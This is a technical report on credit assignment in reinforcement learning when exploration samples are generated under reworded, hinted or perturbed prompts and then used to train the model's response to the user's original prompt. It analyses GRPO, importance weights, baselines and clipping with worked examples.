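# Credit assignment when exploration samples answer a different request than the user's

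## How a sample made for one prompt comes to train another

Credit assignment, in reinforcement learning, is the problem of working out which of a model's choices deserve credit for a reward. Ordinarily, a model makes several attempts at a request, a scoring procedure rates each one, and the training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely when the same request arrives again. Some recent methods instead alter the request by rewording it, attaching a hint, or adding noise to the model's internal representation of it. They collect attempts under the altered version and use them to improve the model's response to the original, which is the only version users give after training. The model may learn to do what the user wanted, or it may learn to do something that only the altered request asked for.

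A model controls a robot arm by taking in camera images and a written instruction and outputting movements. When a user says "close the microwave", the arm grasps a mug, carries it towards the microwave and stalls before touching the door. When the instruction is "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the same model with the same weights pushes the door and sometimes closes it, as Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt Driven Exploration*. The first instruction is the user's prompt, $x$, the only prompt the model receives in use. The second is an exploratory prompt, $z$, which is the changed prompt, or more generally the changed conditioning, under which the model generates a training sample.

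### The ordinary update

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Given a prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over rollouts. A rollout $y$ is one complete sample: an answer, an image, or one attempt by the robot. The model builds it step by step, so its probability is a product,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

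where a step is a token of text, a movement of the arm, or one of the denoising steps by which an image model turns random noise into a picture. (The robot's surroundings contribute factors of their own, but these do not depend on the weights and drop out below.) Write $p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the distribution under the user's prompt and $q(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid z)$ for the distribution under the exploratory one. Both come from the same weights.

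The reward $R(y, x)$ is in the simplest case 1 if the rollout accomplishes the task and 0 if it does not. Training looks for weights that raise the expected reward under the user's prompt, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[R(y,x)]$. A shut door has no derivative with respect to the weights, but the probability of the rollout that shut it does. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of $J$ is

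$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[(R(y,x) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is the policy gradient. The baseline $b$ can be any number that does not depend on the rollout. Probabilities sum to one, so $\nabla \log p$ averages to zero and subtracting $b$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but a good choice of $b$ makes the estimate less noisy. The difference $R - b$ is the advantage, and training makes rollouts with rewards above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable. For an image model, the gradient becomes a sum over denoising steps, with each term multiplied by the finished picture's reward, as in *DiffExp* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The formula uses $x$ twice, first to produce the rollouts and again inside the logarithm.

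Most of the methods at issue use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older algorithms trained a separate network to estimate the baseline. GRPO draws a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt and takes the baseline from their mean reward $\mu$, then divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the arm makes eight attempts and two close the microwave, then $\mu = 0.25$ and $\sigma \approx 0.43$, so each success has an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each failure about $-0.58$. Every step of a rollout receives the rollout's advantage, including steps that did not affect the outcome.

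Rollouts are expensive, so trainers usually take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the current weights no longer match the weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$ that generated the data. The algorithm tracks the drift with a probability ratio,

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

and maximizes the average of $\min\big(r_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a step from a successful rollout stops contributing once it has become 20% more probable than when the model sampled it, and a step from a failed rollout stops once it has become 20% less probable. This is clipping. It works in one direction only: if a successful step has instead become *less* probable, its gradient survives and pulls the probability back up.

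The importance weight $p(y)/q(y)$ lets us use samples from $q$ to estimate averages over $p$, since $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\tfrac{p(y)}{q(y)} f(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[f(y)]$ for any quantity $f$, provided $q$ gives some probability to everything $p$ can produce. Although it looks like the clipped ratio, which compares two states of the weights under one prompt, the importance weight compares two prompts under the same weights.

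### Why ordinary sampling stalls

If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, every $R_i$ equals $\mu$ and every advantage is zero. Eight attempts that all end with the arm holding the mug change nothing. For a task with success rate $s$ and rewards of 0 or 1, the probability that a group contains both outcomes is

$$1 - (1-s)^G - s^G,$$

an expression that Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, use to describe the stall. With groups of eight and a success rate of 1%, only about 7.7% of groups are mixed, so the trainer pays for roughly a hundred attempts per usable group. At a success rate of 50% the figure is about 99.2%. The expression is symmetric, which has a practical consequence for anyone who wants to help the model along: a hint so strong that all eight attempts succeed leaves the trainer with as little as no hint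 at all.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give an exact formula for this dependence. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts succeed, the GRPO update for that prompt, before any clipping, is $\sigma(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$, where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the successful and failed rollouts, and $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The update is largest when half the rollouts succeed and zero when all or none do. From recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would provide no signal, including groups for problems the model always solves and for those it never solves.

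Bigger groups help but take more computation. According to the same paper, a problem with a 50% success rate needs 11 rollouts to get 95% of the gradient that a very large group would give, and a problem with a 5% success rate needs 69. Liao and colleagues point out that skipping the uniform groups saves computation but tilts training towards easier prompts. They also trained a model on 4,500 very hard problems, with 32 rollouts per problem and no hints. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell during training, which they attribute to overfitting on the few problems it could solve.

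Image models stall somewhat differently because their rewards are often graded scores, which seldom tie exactly but can be nearly equal. *PromptRL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar a model's pictures are when they share a prompt, on a scale where 1 means identical. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early model, scored between 0.58 and 0.72, while the later FLUX.1-dev, which follows prompts more closely, scored 0.92 to 0.93. When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, $\sigma$ is tiny, and dividing by it inflates differences that mean very little, as *ExploreNet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes.

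### Ways of changing the request

One remedy is to change the prompt, and the mildest change is a paraphrase. Wang and colleagues train a language model to rewrite each image prompt while keeping its meaning, then mix pictures generated from the rewrites with pictures generated from the original. On FLUX.1-dev, rewriting lowered the similarity score to 0.84 or 0.85.

An added hint supplies information the user did not give. When a group contains no correct answer, Liao and colleagues have the model write a short plan from a reference solution and then attempt the problem again with the plan in view. *P^2O* (2026) describes a related method, in which an automatic search finds a template to wrap around hard questions. More than a third of the questions on which six ordinary attempts had all failed earned a higher reward with the template. Some of that improvement is luck, because a question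 with a 5% success rate has about a one-in-four chance of at least one success in any fresh set of six attempts, even without the template.

The microwave prompt goes further and changes the instruction. "Shut the microwave" would only restate the request, but "push on the microwave door until it shuts" prescribes a method. An arm that hooked the handle and swung the door closed would satisfy the user without following the instruction. Jiang and colleagues deliberately allow this mismatch, and an exploratory prompt may even be ungrammatical or odd in meaning as long as it produces rollouts that accomplish the user's task.

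A change of conditioning need not consist of words. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Rollouts*, append one extra embedding to the prompt, which they make from an ordinary vocabulary token's embedding $e$ by adding random noise:

$$\tilde e = e + \rho\,\frac{\lVert e\rVert}{\sqrt d}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

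where $d$ is the number of entries in $e$ and $\rho$, at 0.12 or 0.18 depending on the model, sets the typical size of the noise relative to $e$. Four of the sixteen rollouts for each problem start from such an input. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding-perturbed Exploration Preference Optimization for Flow Models*, likewise perturb embeddings within groups of images, to keep their rewards from converging.

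Image models have two more settings that affect the samples, and Chae and colleagues adjust both. The first is guidance. At each denoising step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler moves from the prediction without the prompt towards the one with it by a factor $w$. The larger $w$ is, the more closely the image follows the prompt. Chae and colleagues start with $w$ very low, so that the images diverge early, and then raise it to its usual value. The second setting is the weight of individual words in the prompt. Given "a dolphin riding a bike", the model tends to draw the dolphin and omit the bike, and extra weight on "bike" makes the bike more likely to appear.

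Older exploration methods keep the prompt fixed and add noise to actions or weights. Adding noise to actions means sampling tokens at a higher temperature or jittering the arm's movements. Jiang and colleagues argue that this mostly yields variations on one strategy, here several slightly different ways of grasping the mug. Noise added to the weights, drawn once and held for a whole rollout, produces a consistent deviation, but in a direction unrelated to microwaves. A new instruction also affects every step, and it changes the behavior in a meaningful direction. Action noise can be more targeted than plain jitter. Li and colleagues keep the image prompt fixed and train a second network to choose where in the picture's internal representation to add noise.

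The important difference for credit assignment is whether exploration introduces a second request. Noise on actions or weights may shift the distribution of rollouts, but the user's request remains the only one. A reworded prompt adds another, which a rollout may satisfy instead of the user's. Embedding noise falls in between, because it changes what the model is conditioned on without stating anything a person could read as an instruction.

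### Four choices that ordinary training makes as one

In ordinary GRPO, the model samples rollouts from the user's prompt and is updated on that same prompt. The reward measures how well each rollout answers it, and the baseline is the mean reward of the rollouts in its group. When an exploratory prompt is added, designers must choose which prompt to use for each of these four steps.

Suppose the arm closes the microwave door in a rollout generated from the exploratory prompt $z$, "push on the microwave door until it shuts". The trainer must pick the update prompt, which is the prompt under which it computes the rollout's probability when it changes the weights. It can make these movements more probable after $z$, after the user's prompt, "close the microwave", or after both. It must also choose whether to base the reward on whether the microwave is closed, as the user asked, or on whether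 the arm pushed the door, as $z$ specified.

The choice of group can change what a rollout contributes. Suppose four attempts under $x$ all fail, while two of four attempts under $z$ succeed. With separate groups, the attempts under $x$ have zero advantage, and those under $z$ have $+1$ for success or $-1$ for failure. With all eight in one group, the baseline is 0.25, the successes rise to $+1.73$, and the four attempts under $x$, which had no influence before, get $-0.58$ each. The pooled advantages therefore partly measure the difference between the two prompts.

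Published methods combine the choices in different ways:

| Method | Generating prompt | Update prompt | Standard for the reward | Group for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ | Rollouts under $x$ |
| Liao and colleagues | $x$ plus a hint, where needed | The same prompt, hint included | The correct answer to $x$ | Rollouts that share one hint |
| Wang and colleagues | $x$ for some images, rewrites of $x$ for others | Whichever prompt made the image | The image's own prompt, as they write the formula | All images that descend from $x$ |
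| Liu and colleagues | $x$ for 12 rollouts, $x$ plus a noisy embedding for 4 | $x$ | The correct answer to $x$ | All 16 rollouts |

### Five views of the credit

These combinations reflect different ideas about what an exploratory rollout is evidence for. Researchers rarely argue for these ideas explicitly, so most of the views below are inferred from the design of their methods.

- If the reward checks the user's task, a rollout that earns it is good training material for the user's prompt whatever prompt produced it, and an uncorrected update, which trains $x$ on rollouts from $z$ without importance weights, is enough.
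- Rollouts from $z$ can speak for the user's prompt only after the trainer has reweighted them by $p(y)/q(y)$, because the policy gradient for $x$ is an average over what the model does under $x$.
- Each rollout should train the prompt that produced it, and improvement under the user's prompt should come by transfer, through the weights that the two prompts share.
- The trainer should replace the request with one that the rollout does fulfil, which is called relabelling, so that a failed attempt at closing the microwave becomes a sound example of picking up a mug.
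- A rollout carries over the request that produced it, as in context distillation, where a trainer generates samples with an instruction and trains without it precisely so that the model will behave as if the instruction were still there.

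## What the update computes when the prompts differ

The first two of these views differ on whether an exploratory rollout can be used unweighted to train the model on the user's prompt or must first be weighted by $p/q$. For a model that picks from a short list of complete answers, each update can be written in one line, and its effect on the user's expected reward is easy to calculate. The derivations and worked numbers below are this report's own unless attributed to a named paper.

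### Two gradients on one list of answers

Suppose that under the user's prompt the model gives each answer $a$ a score $\ell(a)$, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, $p(a) = e^{\ell(a)}/\sum_c e^{\ell(c)}$. Suppose also that training can move each logit independently of the others. Then

$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial \ell(a)} = \mathbf{1}[y=a] - p(a),$$

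where $\mathbf{1}[y=a]$ is 1 if $y$ is the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. Let $r(a)$ be the reward of answer $a$ by the standard of the user's task, and let $J_p$ and $J_q$ be the mean rewards under $p$ and $q$. Substituting into the policy gradient for the user's prompt gives

$$\frac{\partial J_p}{\partial \ell(a)} = p(a)\,\big(r(a) - J_p\big).$$

An answer's logit rises if the answer's reward is above the average under the user's prompt, and it rises faster the more often that prompt produces the answer.

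The uncorrected update draws answers from $q$ but still differentiates $\log p$. With a baseline $b$, its expected push on the logit of $a$ is

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[(r(y)-b)(\mathbf{1}[y=a]-p(a))\big] = q(a)(r(a)-b) - p(a)(J_q-b).$$

If the baseline is the mean reward of the exploratory group, $b = J_q$, the last term vanishes:

$$g(a) = q(a)\,\big(r(a) - J_q\big).$$

This expression does not depend on $p$. It is the gradient that would improve the exploratory prompt if that prompt had its own logits, but the trainer applies it to the logits of the user's prompt. The weight on each answer, $q(a)$, and the baseline it is compared with, $J_q$, both come from the exploratory prompt instead of the user's.

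In a real group, the mean includes each rollout's own reward. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that this multiplies the expected update by $(G-1)/G$, or 7/8 for a group of eight. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the length of a prompt's update, but the analysis below omits it except where noted. When a trainer pools rollouts from both prompts in one large group, the same formula holds with the blend of $p$ and $q$ in place of $q$.

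### Rewards of 0 and 1

A small step along $g$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the user's expected reward by $\eta$ times the sum of $p(a)(r(a)-J_p)\,g(a)$ over all answers. This is the first-order change, which ignores terms that shrink faster than the step does. For the uncorrected update with a group mean it is

$$\Delta J_p \approx \eta \sum_a p(a)\,q(a)\,\big(r(a)-J_p\big)\big(r(a)-J_q\big).$$

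If every reward is 0 or 1, then $J_p$ and $J_q$ are success rates between 0 and 1. Both brackets are $1$ minus a success rate for a successful answer and $0$ minus a success rate for a failed one. They never have opposite signs, so no term in the sum is negative. To first order, the uncorrected update therefore never lowers the user's success rate, whatever the exploratory prompt, as long as the reward measures success at the user's task.

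This supports training on exploratory successes as they are, since many of these tasks have pass-or-fail rewards. But it does not guarantee much progress, because each answer contributes through the product $p(a)q(a)$, and an answer that only one of the prompts produces therefore contributes almost nothing at first.

### Graded rewards

The proof fails with partial credit, because an answer's reward can be above the mean for the user's prompt but below the mean for the exploratory prompt. For example, suppose three answers have rewards 0, 0.5 and 1. The user's prompt produces them with probabilities $p = (0.49, 0.49, 0.02)$ and the exploratory prompt with $q = (0.02, 0.49, 0.49)$, so the mean rewards are 0.265 and 0.735.

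| Reward of the answer | True gradient on its logit | Uncorrected push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.130 | −0.015 |
| 0.5 | +0.115 | −0.115 |
| 1 | +0.015 | +0.130 |

The uncorrected update suppresses the middling answer, which is the best of those the user's prompt produces regularly. Per unit of learning rate, its probability under the user's prompt falls by 0.027. Only 0.004 of that goes to the best answer, which starts at 2%, and the other 0.023 goes to the worst answer because it already has nearly half the probability. To first order, the user's expected reward falls by about 0.009, whereas the true gradient would raise it by 0.030.

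The best answer's logit still rises, about nine times as much as under the true gradient. If the trainer continues with $q$ fixed, the user's expected reward drops from 0.265 to about 0.224 and then recovers, passing its starting value when the learning rate times the number of steps reaches about 13. The harm in this example is therefore temporary, but a trainer who stops early or judges the method by its first few hundred steps would see a loss. Pooling also helps. If three quarters of the samples come from the user's own prompt, the first-order change is +0.026, nearly as good as under the true gradient.

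### Shared weights

In a real model, the logits for different prompts and answers share weights, so changing one weight moves many logits. Neither result then holds in general. The uncorrected update can lower a 0/1 success rate, and the best answer's logit can fall.

An uncorrected update can lower the success rate under the user's prompt, as an example with one weight shows. A robot arm can close a microwave by hooking the handle or pushing the door, and increasing the weight raises the logit for pushing and lowers the logit for hooking by the same amount. Under the user's prompt, the arm hooks in 40% of attempts, pushes in 10% and fails in the rest. Under the exploratory prompt, it hooks in 10%, pushes in 40% and fails equally often. Exploratory successes are mostly pushes, so the uncorrected update increases the weight, by 0.15 in expectation per unit of learning rate. But under the user's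 prompt the arm succeeds mostly by hooking, and the derivative of its success rate with respect to the weight is −0.15. The first-order change in that success rate is the product, −0.0225 per unit of learning rate. If hooking, pushing and failing each had an independent logit, the change would be +0.0825.

A step along the true gradient $\nabla J_p$ changes $J_p$ by $\eta$ times the gradient's squared length, which cannot be negative in any network. For the uncorrected update, the sign of the change depends on how much success on the two prompts relies on the same weights, which cannot be determined by algebra alone.

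### Which success the model learns

When several answers earn the same reward, the sampler determines which of them training favors. Suppose that under the exploratory prompt, the arm closes the microwave by pushing the door in 45% of attempts and by hooking the handle in 5%, and fails in the other half. Suppose also that $q$ stays fixed while the trainer takes many steps.

Without a baseline, the push on each logit is $q(a)r(a) - p(a)J_q$, which is zero when

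$$p(a) = \frac{q(a)\,r(a)}{J_q}.$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, this is $q$ restricted to its successes, which are 90% pushing and 10% hooking. The starting habits under the user's prompt do not affect the result. In *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) prove convergence for any fixed sampler that gives every answer some probability. They also point out that with these rewards and no baseline, the method is supervised learning on the successes.

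With the group mean as baseline, there is no such resting point. Each logit moves at the constant rate $q(a)(r(a)-J_q)$, which is 0.225 for pushing and 0.025 for hooking. The gap between the logits grows without limit, and the model ends up pushing every time, even if the user's prompt originally made hooking nine times as likely. Arnal and colleagues' theorem also covers baselines between zero and the group mean. With these numbers, it implies that hooking disappears altogether if the baseline is above about 0.17.

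Ordinary training can also drift towards one method. Under the true gradient, however, the logit rises faster for the method that the user's prompt already favours, so the drift reinforces the model's existing response to the user. The uncorrected update instead reinforces the model's response to the exploratory prompt. Here the model learns to push, which the user never asked for but has no particular reason to mind, though in other tasks the user might.

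Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, offer another way to see the role of the baseline. They rewrite the uncorrected update in terms of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another. With 0/1 rewards, their result reduces to minimizing

$$J_q\,\mathrm{KL}(q_S \,\|\, p) - b\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $q_S$ is $q$ restricted to successes. The first term draws the policy towards the sampler's successes. A positive baseline drives it away from the sampler as a whole, and that second term can grow without bound, since the policy can always make some sampled failure less likely still.

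With graded rewards, using the group mean as the baseline can make training settle on an answer that is not the best. Suppose the exploratory prompt produces an answer worth 1 in 5% of samples, an answer worth 0.8 in 50%, and worthless answers otherwise. The mean reward is 0.45, so the update pushes toward the best answer with weight 0.05 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.0275 and toward the second best with weight 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.45) = 0.175, and training settles on the second best. In an experiment with 100 options whose rewards ranged from 0 to 1, Arnal and colleagues found that the expected reward did not rise above about 0.89 with any baseline, although the best option was worth 0.999. Once the baseline reached the sampler's mean of 0.54, the final policy kept a single option.

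Their language-model runs show a similar break. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems and refreshed the sampler only every 250 steps. All seven runs with the baseline at the group mean collapsed, while lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable. The sampler was an old copy of the model answering the same prompt, so the result bears on exploratory prompts only by analogy. A trainer who draws fresh exploratory rollouts at every step also never holds $q$ fixed for long, so the limits above show which way the updates push the model more than where training will end.

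### Conditions for leaving the best policy alone

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask which updates would leave an already optimal policy unchanged when the samples come from another policy. They prove that, without a KL penalty, each rollout's weight must be proportional to its probability under the optimal policy divided by its probability under the sampler, except for rollouts whose reward equals the baseline. The uncorrected update gives every rollout a weight of one, which does not satisfy this condition.

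Failing the test is harmful mainly when rewards are graded, because an answer worth 0.8 can then displace the one worth 1. With 0/1 rewards and one correct answer, the uncorrected update at the optimum pushes further towards that answer. If there are several correct answers, it moves probability among them without lowering the reward.

Cao and colleagues also pass the test without importance weights. They add to each reward a penalty $-\beta \log(p(a)/p_{\text{ref}}(a))$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, usually the model before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength. At the optimum of this new objective, the penalized reward is the same for every answer the reference model can give. Every advantage measured from the group mean is then zero, so the update is zero no matter which prompt supplied the samples. However, the penalty changes the objective and keeps the policy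 near the reference. Their proof also requires an environment with no randomness of its own. Text generation meets this requirement because the next state is the text so far plus one token, but a robot arm generally does not. Their guarantee for finite data also requires the sampler to cover everything the candidate policies might do, and a prompt chosen to provoke one behavior is unlikely to produce such coverage.

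### When a baseline stops being harmless

A baseline leaves the expected update unchanged when the samples come from $p$, but generally not when they come from $q$. If the trainer gives each exploratory sample a weight $f$, which may be zero for discarded samples, the baseline adds

$$-b\,\Big(q(a)f(a) - p(a)\sum_c q(c)f(c)\Big)$$

to the push on $\ell(a)$. This vanishes for every answer only if $q(a)f(a)$ is proportional to $p(a)$, as it is with full importance weights. Filtering or down-weighting breaks the proportion.

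Consider a robot arm that always succeeds in closing a microwave. It hooks the handle in 90% of attempts under the user's prompt and in 10% under the exploratory prompt, and otherwise pushes the door. Every attempt earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, perhaps because the trainer averages over many tasks. With full importance weights, 9 for a hook and 1/9 for a push, the expected update is zero. Now suppose the trainer discards rollouts with weights above 5 to keep a few of them from dominating the batch. This removes every hook, and the expected update from the remaining samples raises the logit for pushing by 0.045 and lowers the logit for hooking by the same amount. The model starts to change its method even though both methods earn the same reward. Without any weights or filter, the same baseline raises the logit for pushing by 0.4.

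Han and Hu show that once a trainer truncates, masks or clips the importance weights, adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update, just as moving the baseline can. Scoring answers −1 and +1 instead of 1 and 3 would then train the model differently. Subtracting the group mean removes this dependence, and in the microwave example it makes every advantage zero. The update then estimates the covariance between the reward and the weighted gradient, which equals the user's gradient only when the weights are exact or the two distributions coincide. Han and Hu also find that applying altered weights token by token introduces another bias, which subtracting the group mean does not remove.

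Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline by $\delta$ below the group mean is the same as adding, with weight $\delta$, supervised learning on everything the sampler produced, including failures. For an exploratory prompt, the resulting error pushes the model to behave under $x$ as it already behaves under $z$, regardless of reward. Cao and colleagues recommend a small shift of this kind for old data because it keeps the policy close to behavior for which rewards are available. When the samples answer a different request, the shift also trains the policy to copy the response to that request.

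### What importance weighting keeps

Suppose there are only two possible answers, a success and a failure, and the model succeeds 1% of the time with the user's prompt and 50% of the time with the exploratory prompt. The importance weights are then $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$ for a success and $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$ for a failure.

One attempt under the user's prompt estimates the 1% success rate with a variance of $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$. One weighted exploratory attempt returns 0.02 half the time and 0 the other half, so its average is still 0.01, but its variance is only $0.5 \times 0.02^2 - 0.01^2 = 0.0001$. One exploratory attempt therefore estimates the user's success rate as accurately as the average of 99 ordinary attempts.

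The push on the success logit is a different matter:

- The true gradient is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$.
- The importance-weighted update has the same expected value, 0.0099.
- The uncorrected update has an expected value of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, about 25 times as large.

The uncorrected update is larger than the ordinary one because it is biased. Weighting removes the bias and keeps the reduction in variance, so training estimates the right direction much more precisely, while the average update is no larger than in ordinary training. With only two outcomes, the biased update still points in the right direction and behaves like a larger learning rate. In large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the ratio between the uncorrected and ordinary updates from 25 to about 5, because it enlarges the update more when success is rare. With more than two answers, as in the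 graded example, the bias can also change the update's direction.

An importance-weighted exploratory prompt makes a rare success appear reliably in the samples, but the success still gets its proper small weight. A designer who wants faster initial improvement has to accept the bias or justify it some other way.

### Support and long rollouts

The 99-fold gain depends on the exploratory prompt producing more of what the estimate needs, but an exploratory prompt can also make something rarer. If the user's prompt hooks the handle in 9% of attempts and the exploratory prompt in 0.1%, a hook appears about once in a thousand exploratory rollouts and carries a weight of 90. Most batches contain no hooks. If $q$ gives hooks zero probability, no weighting can correct for their absence, which is the problem of support. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) proves that, in a simple choice among fixed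 options, an importance-weighted method converges to the best option as long as the sampler's smallest probability shrinks more slowly than roughly one over the square root of the number of training steps.

The second moment of the weights measures how uneven they are:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^2\right] = \sum_a \frac{p(a)^2}{q(a)} = e^{D_2(p\|q)}.$$

The variance of the weights is $e^{D_2} - 1$, where $D_2$ is the Rényi divergence of order 2. This distance-like quantity is zero when $p$ and $q$ are equal and grows quickly where $p$ is much larger than $q$. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) gives the general form of this variance identity, and Jiang and colleagues apply it to pairs of prompts.

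Dividing the number of samples by the second moment gives an approximate effective sample size, the number of samples from $p$ that would be about as informative. The two-outcome case has a second moment of 1.96, so 100 exploratory attempts have an effective sample size of 51. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) describes a ratio of one half as the loss of half the samples. For estimating the success rate, however, those 100 attempts are as informative as 9,900 samples from $p$. The effective sample size depends only on the weights, not on what the trainer is estimating, so it can greatly understate how informative a well-chosen exploratory prompt is.

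Length is a harder problem because the weight of a whole rollout is the product of one ratio per token. If each token adds only 0.01 to the divergence, 1,000 tokens add 10, and the second moment is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. By the rule above, 22,000 exploratory answers would provide about as much information as one answer to the user's own prompt. Researchers call this the curse of horizon, and Cao and colleagues consider it severe enough to rule out whole-rollout weights for language models.

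Jiang and colleagues measured how much a robot model's action probabilities differed under the two prompts. The KL divergence from the exploratory to the user's prompt averaged 1.21 per action at the start of training and 0.34 after 120 steps. The average ratio of an action's probability under the user's prompt to its probability under the exploratory prompt rose from 0.91 at the start to 0.98 by the end. Over samples from $q$, that average should be 1 if $q$ covers everything $p$ does. The shortfall may have arisen because the batches seldom contained the movements the user's prompt favoured, though Jiang and colleagues do not propose this explanation.

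A common alternative is to weight each token by its own ratio without multiplying the ratios together. The weights stay moderate, but they correct only the choice of the next token, and the preceding text still comes from the exploratory prompt. Suppose the arm first heads for the door with probability 1% under the user's prompt and 50% under the exploratory one, then pushes hard enough half the time under either prompt. The per-step ratio corrects the update for the first choice exactly. The ratio for the second choice is one, which leaves its update 50 times too large because the arm reaches the door 50 times as often as it would under the user's prompt.

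Theory developed for slightly outdated samples is of little use here. In *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on how much importance-weighted GRPO improves the reward. The bound subtracts twice the total variation distance between the current policy and the sampler, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. With success rates of 1% and 50%, that distance is 0.49 and the deduction is 0.98. The remaining terms are at most zero in this case, so the theorem guarantees at best that the success rate will not fall by more than 0.98. For a sampler a few updates old, the deduction would be small and the bound useful.

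### Covariate shift

Statisticians call part of this problem covariate shift, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed in 2000. Under covariate shift, the inputs follow one distribution in the training data and another in use, while the distribution of outputs for any given input stays the same. Weighting each training example by the ratio of the two input densities corrects for the difference.

Here, the rollout is the input and the reward is the output. Changing the prompt changes how often each rollout occurs but not its reward, provided the scorer judges it by the user's task. A shut door gets a reward of 1 whichever instruction led the arm to shut it. This part of the assumption holds, which is why $p/q$ is the right weight. It fails if the scorer grades a rollout against the exploratory prompt, because the same picture or movement could then get different rewards under the two prompts, and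 reweighting the rollouts would not correct this.

The analogy to covariate shift fails if the prompt is the input and the rollout is the output. Under covariate shift, the distribution of outputs given an input stays fixed. Attaching a model's answers to $z$ to the prompt $x$ changes that distribution, because the model's answers to $x$ are distributed differently.

### Three ratios that look alike

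With two prompts, there are three natural ways to write the probability ratio that GRPO clips, and changing one variable in the code can switch between them. The table compares them for the case with success rates of 1% and 50%, using a clipping range of 0.2 and no division by the standard deviation.

| Ratio | Value before the first step | Expected push on the user's success logit | Point at which clipping stops a success |
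|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ in both places: $\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid z)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid z)}$ | 1 | None, except through shared weights | Success under $z$ passes 60% |
| $x$ in both places: $\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$ | 1 | 0.25 | Success under $x$ passes 1.2% |
| $x$ over $z$: $\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid z)}$ | 0.02 for a success, 1.98 for a failure | 0.0099 | Success under $x$ passes 60% |

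With $z$ in both places, the trainer runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the exploratory prompt. Jiang and colleagues do this for one of their robot models. For the others, they use a square-root ratio that blends the two prompts.

Using $x$ in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio produces the uncorrected update. The ratio starts at one, so the training logs would not show that the samples came from another prompt. Clipping limits the damage because it soon stops the update from raising a successful sample's probability any further, however large the biased gradient is.

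Because the ratio of $x$ over $z$ contains the importance weight, clipping no longer tracks how far the weights have moved since sampling. A success whose probability starts at 1% could in principle reach 60% on one batch before the clip applies. Other rollouts lose their gradient before any training has happened, as Jiang and colleagues note for their blended ratio. These are successes that are more than 20% likelier under the user's prompt than under the exploratory prompt, and failures that are more than 20% less likely. Dropping the failures is mostly harmless because the user's prompt seldom produces them, but the dropped successes are the ones the model is already most likely to produce from the user's prompt.

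## The view that scoring against the user's task is enough

A simple argument for training the user's prompt on exploratory rollouts, without correcting for their source, is that the reward $R(y, x)$ does not depend on the exploration prompt $z$. If the right answer to a problem is 49 and the model writes 49, the checker gives a reward of 1, whatever prompt the model was given. The trainer can therefore take a correct solution found under $z$ and directly make it more probable under the user's prompt $x$.

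Supervised training already works like this. It raises the probability of worked solutions from textbooks or other models, usually without regard to how likely the model was to write them itself. Exploratory rollouts should be easier to learn from, since the same weights produced them. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, give some evidence that the model can often produce the missing solutions. When a first group of attempts at a problem had all failed, instructing the model to use another of its own solution strategies solved more problems than sampling again without instructions. However, they picked the best alternative strategy with hindsight, which overstates the benefit.

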